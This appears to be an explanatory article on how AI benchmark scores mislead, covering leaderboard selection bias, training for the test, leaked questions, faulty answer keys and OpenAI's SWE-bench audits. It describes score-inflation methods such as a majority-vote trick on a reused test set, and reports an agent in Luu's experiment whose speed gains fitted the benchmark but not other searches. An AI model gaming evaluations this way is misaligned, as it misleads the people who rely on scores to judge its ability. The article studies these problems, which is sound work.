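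The check also doesn't show how much the people contributed. According to a passage quoted in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. In a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Even when a prompt is generic, expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or checking its work.

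### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

In biology, it can be hard to tell whether a finding is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

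Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

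If Mestre is right that the findings match, Anthropic was not the first to find the system. That matters more for scientific credit than for measuring Claude's ability, because if the agents found it without help, they still did something that had taken specialists real work, as the schoolgirl did with her proof. Judging their ability depends mainly on whether the search was independent and how much people steered it, and outsiders can't check either. The value of the finding was also unclear, since in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

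The case also raises a concern about tests like those of Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues, which rely on the model not having seen the answer. Researchers now routinely discuss their drafts with chatbots, so an AI company may already have received a result before it is published.

### Are checkable and open-ended work drifting apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so neither the essay nor the study independently supports the other.

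One plausible reason for such a gap is that when a program can check the result, a developer can let a model practise on millions of problems and reward each success. An agent can also keep trying variations until a score goes up, even without a new idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw this when it let agents do research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best were all similar to published ones.

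But part of the apparent gap may come from how it is measured. A proof counts as a success even if only one attempt in a thousand produces it, while Kirgis and colleagues graded one paper from each run. There is also no common scale for comparing progress on open-ended work with progress in mathematics. Showing that the gap is growing would require giving the same open-ended test to successive generations of models. Epoch AI tried newer models on its task, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and built its method on SDPO without mentioning it.

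## Overfitting to a test

A score can mislead even when the model has never seen the questions or answers. People call several such problems "overfitting", and a tester needs a different check for each.

In the textbook sense, a model overfits its training data. A research community can also overfit a test set by reusing it. Researchers try many models, keep the ones that score well and build on them, until the models they keep suit those particular questions. Developers can also train a model for a test by using other questions to teach it the test's format and subject.

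The usual check compares two scores:

gap = accuracy on the training data − accuracy on the test data

A program that looks up stored answers has a gap of nearly 100 points between its training and test scores. But this gap can only reveal overfitting to the training data. Suppose a model scores 95% on its training data and 80% on the test, a gap of 15 points. If reusing the test set raises the test score to 83%, the gap falls to 12 points and the model looks better. To detect this, a tester needs a new test set from the same source.

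Testers can't detect training for the test just by using a new test set. A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions will do just as well on new ones, so strictly speaking it hasn't overfitted. Testers have to change the format or give every model the same practice.

### Picking the best of many scores

Reuse can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that it would get 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

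√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or just over 1.4 percentage points. Now suppose a developer makes 27 variants of the model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and publishes only the best score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores lies on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The published model will therefore score about 72.9%, nearly three points too high, although it is no better than the other 26. This is selection bias, and it grows slowly with the number of variants:

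| Variants tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points |

In practice the bias is often smaller, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

The harm can be much greater when a developer uses the scores for more than choosing the best entry. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key, a developer who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers, and the best set would score about 55%. The developer could then reverse all the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answer each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. The sets would now average about 51.3% correct, and combining them by vote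 would raise the score to about 79%. On new questions, the developer would still score about 50%.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) warned that once a team changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the usual statistical guarantee no longer applies. The score can then keep rising without any improvement in the model's true performance.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

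*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of publishing the best of many scores. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, some companies could test several model variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google had ten. The team found no private variants from academic labs.

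To see how much luck affected the scores, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test variants, and that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer who publishes only the best of many scores exploits that noise.

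LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures, reporting a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by about 14 points. The bias is larger with fewer votes. The ratings in the Aya experiment had margins of about 20 points either way, and with errors of that size the best of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 20 points.

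A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning only 51.6% of votes, but it can move a model up several places. The bias fades after release, because the new votes weren't used to choose the winning variant. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If the winning variant had 3,000 votes before its release, about three fifths of the original bias would remain after those 2,000 new votes.

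LMArena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is true if the variants really differ and the developer releases the one it tested. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the site was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version Meta had released publicly. Willison, who writes a blog about software, complained that LMArena's first response ignored the hidden scores. If a company publishes only one of 27 scores, outsiders can't use the other 26 to help judge how good its models usually are.

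Neither side is neutral, since most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain such cases with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, which Singh and colleagues also quote, is more careful: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

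Models with higher benchmark scores usually have more of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Once developers work to raise the score, some will find methods that raise it without improving the ability, and this relationship weakens. How much it weakens depends on which methods are easiest. If the easiest way to score higher is to build a better model, the score can be a target for years and still be useful.

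AI agents are making the other methods easier. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes having an agent spend a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns, with instructions not to overfit. The result was 1.4 times as fast as a leading program on a fairly comprehensive benchmark. On a different set of searches it was ten times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu stopped waiting. After Luu told the agent that a hidden set of searches would also count, its improvements carried over somewhat better to other searches.

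### Years of reuse did surprisingly little harm

ImageNet should be a clear victim of Goodhart's law, because researchers competed on the same images for almost a decade. The same goes for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for both, using the original sources and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

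- the adaptivity gap, which is the old score minus the model's true accuracy on the old kind of image
- the distribution gap, which is its true accuracy on the old kind of image minus that on the new kind
- the generalization gap, which is its true accuracy on the new kind of image minus the new score

Only the adaptivity gap comes from reuse. The generalization gap is chance, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. All the models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. Here are some of the results:

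| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| An older method (random features) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best models lost the fewest points. If reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude instead that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest new images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

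The best models lose less accuracy on the new images, but this is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gets 98% right fails on only a few images to begin with. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve adjusts for this. After the conversion, the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list in their main results all lose nearly the same amount. We would expect this if the new images were harder for every model and reusing the old test had little effect.

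Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which competitors see their scores on one set of data throughout the contest, but a separate set, used only once, decides the winner. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 of these contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably deliver rankings, not scores. Models' accuracies often change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but their order tends to stay the same. Hardt's group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset designed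 to match ImageNet only in size and number of classes. Its images come from a crude web search and were not carefully checked by people. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that well-known image models, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

This is more useful to a researcher choosing between two designs than to someone who wants to know what a system can do.

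Several things probably kept the harm small. Allouah and Duchi describe Blum and Hardt's explanation that researchers mostly respond to clear new records. Most attempts set no record, so researchers learn little from them. The voting trick with random answers would fail if researchers responded only to clear new records, because it needs the score of every set of answers.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes another explanation to Arora and Zhang. It is based on how long a description of the model would have to be for an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If ten yes-or-no choices are enough to describe the model, there are only 1,024 such models. Picking the best of them adds less than five points on a test with 1,000 questions (see the table of selection bias).

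### Why language models may be different

A leaderboard for language models usually shows many scores, such as coding, mathematics, safety and cost. With more ways to be the best, many more submissions set some kind of record, and developers learn more about the test questions from each one. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of criteria can greatly affect how large the test set must be to keep the best scores trustworthy. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles it. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and the same increase in submissions multiplies it by about 32.

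Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real language-model benchmarks with a version of the voting trick. Each submission was a program that sent each question to one of two models at random, and the attacker combined the submissions by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the separate scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated. But the attacks used up to 32,768 submissions and deliberately exploited the scores. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

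Rankings also become less reliable when only some developers tune to the test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) mentions a model that researchers deliberately tuned on the test set and that then reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. If everyone tunes about equally, the order may stay the same. Image researchers at least had the same training images, but developers of language models each choose their own training data, so nobody can assume that their models are equally well prepared for a test.

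### Training for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much preparation matters by testing 56 base models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Base models have learned to continue text but haven't had the later training that makes a chatbot. Models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing. Around that date, developers began to report practices such as mixing questions and answers into the training text.

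The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same material for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The advantage of the newer models disappeared on both tests. Models also moved in the rankings by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, with one model moving 21 places.

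The results of another experiment don't fit the alternative explanation that the questions had leaked. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers checked which answer each model rated most probable as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU, removing the list of options made the advantage disappear. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily gaining knowledge.

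This also helps explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that remain under a smoother scoring rule. On MMLU, models normally do no better than guessing until their training has used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, their scores began to improve at about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth as much. The smaller models seem to have already had some of the knowledge but not the skill of answering by choosing a letter.

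The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model more than the test's format. The newer models' 19-point lead may well have been real skill at word problems, which the older models then acquired too. The experiment shows only that the newer models had no lasting advantage for the amount of computing used to train them.

### Giving every model the same preparation

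Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think that nobody can effectively ban or detect training for a test, so they propose that testers give every model the same practice first. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with practice. If there were no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before the practice and 88% after it.

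After all the models had practised for the tests, a single factor explained 86% of the differences between their scores, compared with 70% for ordinary scores. Some of the apparent variety of abilities in ordinary scores may therefore come from differences in preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so it isn't surprising that the larger ones did better on nearly everything once all had practised. The method may be worse at distinguishing models of similar size.

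It is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks have no training questions and that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. The choice of practice material can also matter. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's score on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which examples they trained it with.

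Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example and then on the test questions without their answers. On the test questions, it gets a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. When the researchers trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the models did almost equally well on both, which suggests that they had not simply overfitted to the questions they practised on.

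Wang and Heckel used the method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family and several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In direct tests, those versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After the practice, the gap nearly vanished. Since the original model had received almost no outside information, it could probably have solved most of the extra problems from the beginning. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, so it may have gained something that the original couldn't reach by practising on its own answers.

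Unfamiliar tests can also make people underrate models. On a benchmark in which models diagnose patients from their records, Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first, but after the same kind of practice their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. Someone who saw only the first result would have attributed it to a lack of medical knowledge.

### When is preparation cheating?

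Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organizers let everybody do the same. But altitude training makes a runner fitter, whereas some preparation for a benchmark doesn't make a model more capable.

A reasonable way to judge a higher score is to check whether the model has also improved at the tasks the score is supposed to represent. A model that practises word problems and can then solve new ones in any format has learned some arithmetic reasoning. If it has only learned to choose letters on multiple-choice questions, it has gained a real but minor skill, and its higher score is not evidence of greater knowledge. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test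 built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed prompts, so the gain may not carry over to its own voters, but the training still mostly improved one kind of score.

The better comparison also depends on who will use the model. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should care about how well the model performs after further training, so comparing models after equal preparation is more useful to it. A person who types a question into a chatbot gets the model as it is, and benefits if the developer has already trained it to handle such questions.

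Preparing a model for a test is harder to defend when one side hides the preparation or denies it to the other. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that a company may search for the best settings for its own new model but copy its competitors' older scores from elsewhere. The resulting table wrongly suggests that the models were equally prepared.

Giving all models equal practice does not remove the advantage of one that has memorized the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers.

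## Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items, their answers or close variants. It can raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A faulty answer key also distorts scores, by marking right answers wrong or wrong answers right. In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, each problem made the other worse.

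### What a leak can contain

A language model's training text might include the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, with or without its answer, 18. It might also include a version about hens, a French translation, or a teacher's blog post that explains how to solve it. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that such leaks raise scores in different ways and by different amounts. Indirect leaks are hard to avoid because questions from popular benchmarks often end up in forums, blog posts and teaching material, according to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025).

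A model can also memorize an answer without using it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) leaked answers on purpose to measure how much a leak changes a score. Singh used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values for the answer. Nothing in a task showed which value was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh gave two copies of each model extra training, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, then compared the copies on every task.

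Copies that hadn't seen an answer got about 25% right, as expected from guessing. Copies that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. The gain was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after the names and structure of the data changed. Even though each answer had appeared 64 times in the extra training, the models still got roughly two thirds of the tasks wrong. The size of the gain also depends on Singh's settings, such as how strongly to apply the extra training. The experiment shows that leaks can raise scores, even on reworded questions, but it doesn't measure how many points a real leak adds.

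### Ways to look for a leak

Developers can search their training text for runs of words that also appear in the test. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and similar devices, describes a typical check. The developers looked for shared sequences of five words, gave more weight to rare ones, and compared the answers as well as the questions. They also searched by meaning, which can catch reworded questions, but they ran this search only on the data used for later training. A reworded question in the much larger pretraining text could have gone undetected.

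Outsiders usually can't search a model's training text for leaked test questions, so they look for indirect signs. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried two methods on the same 513 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. One was a web search, which found much of the wording together with the right answer for 13.8% of the questions. A model could have seen those questions in training, but the search doesn't show whether it did.

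The other method tests whether a model can fill in a missing part of a question. Reddy and Karmakar tried this with six models, hiding either a wrong option or a word of the question. An average of 72.5% of the questions looked memorized, five times as many as in the web search. That is probably far too high, because anyone who has studied biology can fill the gap in "the ___ is the powerhouse of the cell". The models reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memorization. Even then, a model might have guessed the option, just as someone who sees the options 2, 4 and 8 may well guess that the missing one is 16.

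Completion tests can also miss a leak. A model may have learned the answer to a question without being able to recite the question, or its developer may have trained it not to recite long passages.

Some methods for detecting leaked questions use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order, so if a model assigns that order a higher probability than shuffled ones, it was probably trained on the file. As Braun notes, this misses questions that appeared in the training data individually or were reworded. Membership inference instead tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, using signs such as unusually high probabilities. For large language models, it does little better than chance when the texts used in training are otherwise similar to those that weren't.

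Another method compares a model's confidence in a text with and without other examples from the same dataset in the prompt. Examples normally help, so if they make the model less confident, it may have memorized the text. With this method, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of memorization in 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on which of four small open models it tested. When the arithmetic operations were given new meanings, the figure was zero for every model. The paper concludes that GSM8K had partly leaked. But examples are unusually helpful when a model has to learn what the operations mean, so we would expect a low figure on the altered version even without a leak. Training on GSM8K's training problems, which developers may legitimately use, could also raise the figure for the original version, because they are in the same style as the tested samples. *Detecting Data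 Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* reports that related but unseen text can score as high as 60%.

Publication dates can also help reveal a leak. If a model does much better on questions published before its training data ends than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier questions, or the later ones may be harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on old questions and 65% on new ones, while a second model that can't have seen either set falls from 70% to 58%. Then about 12 of the first model's 15-point drop probably come from difficulty, and only about three could come from a leak.

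Since every method misses some kinds of leak, "no contamination detected" is weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose 50 of 100 benchmarks have leaked into a model's training data, and a detector catches 30% of leaks with no false alarms. It will flag 15 benchmarks and pass the other 85, of which 35 have leaked, so a benchmark that passes still has a 41% chance of being contaminated. Braun's own detector, which analyzes a model's internal activity, found nothing even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions.

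### GSM8K with new questions

The most direct check is to test models on new questions of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did with new images for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with about as many steps and similar-sized answers as the old ones. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

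Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorization caused part of the drop. Memorization doesn't fully explain their scores, since even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

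A model that shows no drop may still have seen the old problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. More likely, the model was good enough to solve the problems whether or not it remembered them. Some newer small models still show a drop. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2% to 7% for the SDAR-Chat models, one of which scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 82.6% on GSM1k.

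An easier way to get new questions is to alter old ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. The researchers also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and can't reason logically.

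The results for changed names and numbers were weaker than they first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With 100 original problems, each is worth one percentage point, so small drops can easily be due to chance. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The reanalysis doesn't cover the irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much larger.

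Some later models cope well with irrelevant information. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on altered versions of the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the originals right and about 97% of those with irrelevant sentences, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 94% of both sets right. But the added sentences left the numbers and the answers unchanged, so a model that had memorized the answers would also have passed. They may also have been less misleading than the one about small kiwis. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four models, including these two, pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and usually just calculated an answer.

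### When the answer key is wrong

GSM8K also contains questions with no single right answer. In one, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas divides 40 more cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The number of cows in eight of the stalls, which the question asks for, is 176 if there are twenty stalls and 192 if there are ten. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty, but its table shows that the researchers removed 26 of 300 questions for such reasons and corrected the answer to one more, for a total of 9%.

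Faulty questions can also hide a model's real mistakes. When scores on an old test level off at around 95%, people tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key and move on to a harder test. After the researchers cleaned 15 such benchmarks, they found that models still made real mistakes on most of them. For example, given a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", most of the models they tested in early 2025 couldn't tell whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

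Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of this sample had errors. Weighted by subject size, the estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, mostly because the answer key was wrong. The key for one formal logic question counts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two mean the same thing. Some chemistry questions had lost their last option because a program had mistaken part of the question for the first option.

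These errors lower the scores of good models and narrow the gaps between them. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the ones without errors. Gema and colleagues stress that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. That exaggerates the change, because the 16th place comes from a longer list of models, and Llama tied with three others for first.

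Errors in an answer key can help detect a leak. A model that is competent in the subject should give a different answer from the key when the key is wrong, so if its answers often match the key's errors, it may have memorized the key. In law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorization. This evidence is weak because "faulty" includes questions that are merely unclear, and a model can often infer the intended answer to those.

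As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are actually errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong and one of its answers differs from the key, the model's answer is probably the wrong one. But if the model gets only 1% wrong, the key is wrong in about five out of six such cases.

In October 2026, a test of research-level physics turned out to have mistakes in its answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. The experts who had contributed those problems then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The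 experts may have searched harder for mistakes because a strong model disagreed with them, but the answers are numbers that would be hard to guess, so the agreement after correction is good evidence that Astra was right.

The remaining problem was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no model solved it. Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". They also can't rule out a leak, because some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Even without web access, Astra solved 46 problems, many of which require formulas from published papers, so it had evidently memorized much of the literature. The results would be contaminated if the model had seen the solutions, but not merely because it remembered formulas, which physicists also do.

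### SWE-bench and its two audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source programs written in Python. The model gets a user's report of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that the program passes automatic tests the model can't see. Those tests come from the original repair. This caused trouble because programmers had written them to check that particular repair, not every possible solution.

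OpenAI tried to fix this in 2024. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 tasks selected became SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to report progress. In the six months to early 2026, the best scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

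OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks were seriously flawed. That is about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit doesn't cover the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests evidently accept some correct solutions, but some of the tests may also accept bad ones.

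In about 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of data a program uses. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

In about 26 others, the tests checked things that the description didn't ask for. For example, a task from sympy, an algebra program, describes one error in a function that calculates roots in modular arithmetic. The original repair fixed three errors in that function, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the error described but failed because of the other two.

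If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model with 80.9% would have solved almost 97% of the sound tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a program for building websites, but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the idea that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it is listed in the release notes for version 4.1. So the model passed because it remembered what Django's programmers had done.

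To look for more such cases of memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different company, for up to 15 turns per task. Given a hint from the task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair for another Django task, including a condition that the hint didn't mention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the correct file and function for a different task and quoted a code comment verbatim. Given only a task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair.

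GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had. Gemini's case is the most convincing because its prompt contained so little information. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to its score.

Memorization matters most on the flawed tasks. A model that programs well can pass a sound task without having seen the solution, so memorizing it may not help. But memorization may be almost the only way to pass a task with an unstated requirement. Suppose two models each solve 397 of the 418 sound tasks, and one also passes 30 of the flawed ones because it has memorized what their tests require. They will score 79.4% and 85.4%, a six-point gap even though they program equally well. As models get closer to solving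 all the sound tasks, memorization can account for more of the difference between their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had also found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

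This estimate and the score of 80.3% are hard to reconcile unless the model also passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed the following numbers of passes on broken ones:

| Estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final judgment | 200 | 531 | 56 |
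| OpenAI's rounded figure of 30% | 219 | 512 | 75 |
| Human engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 |

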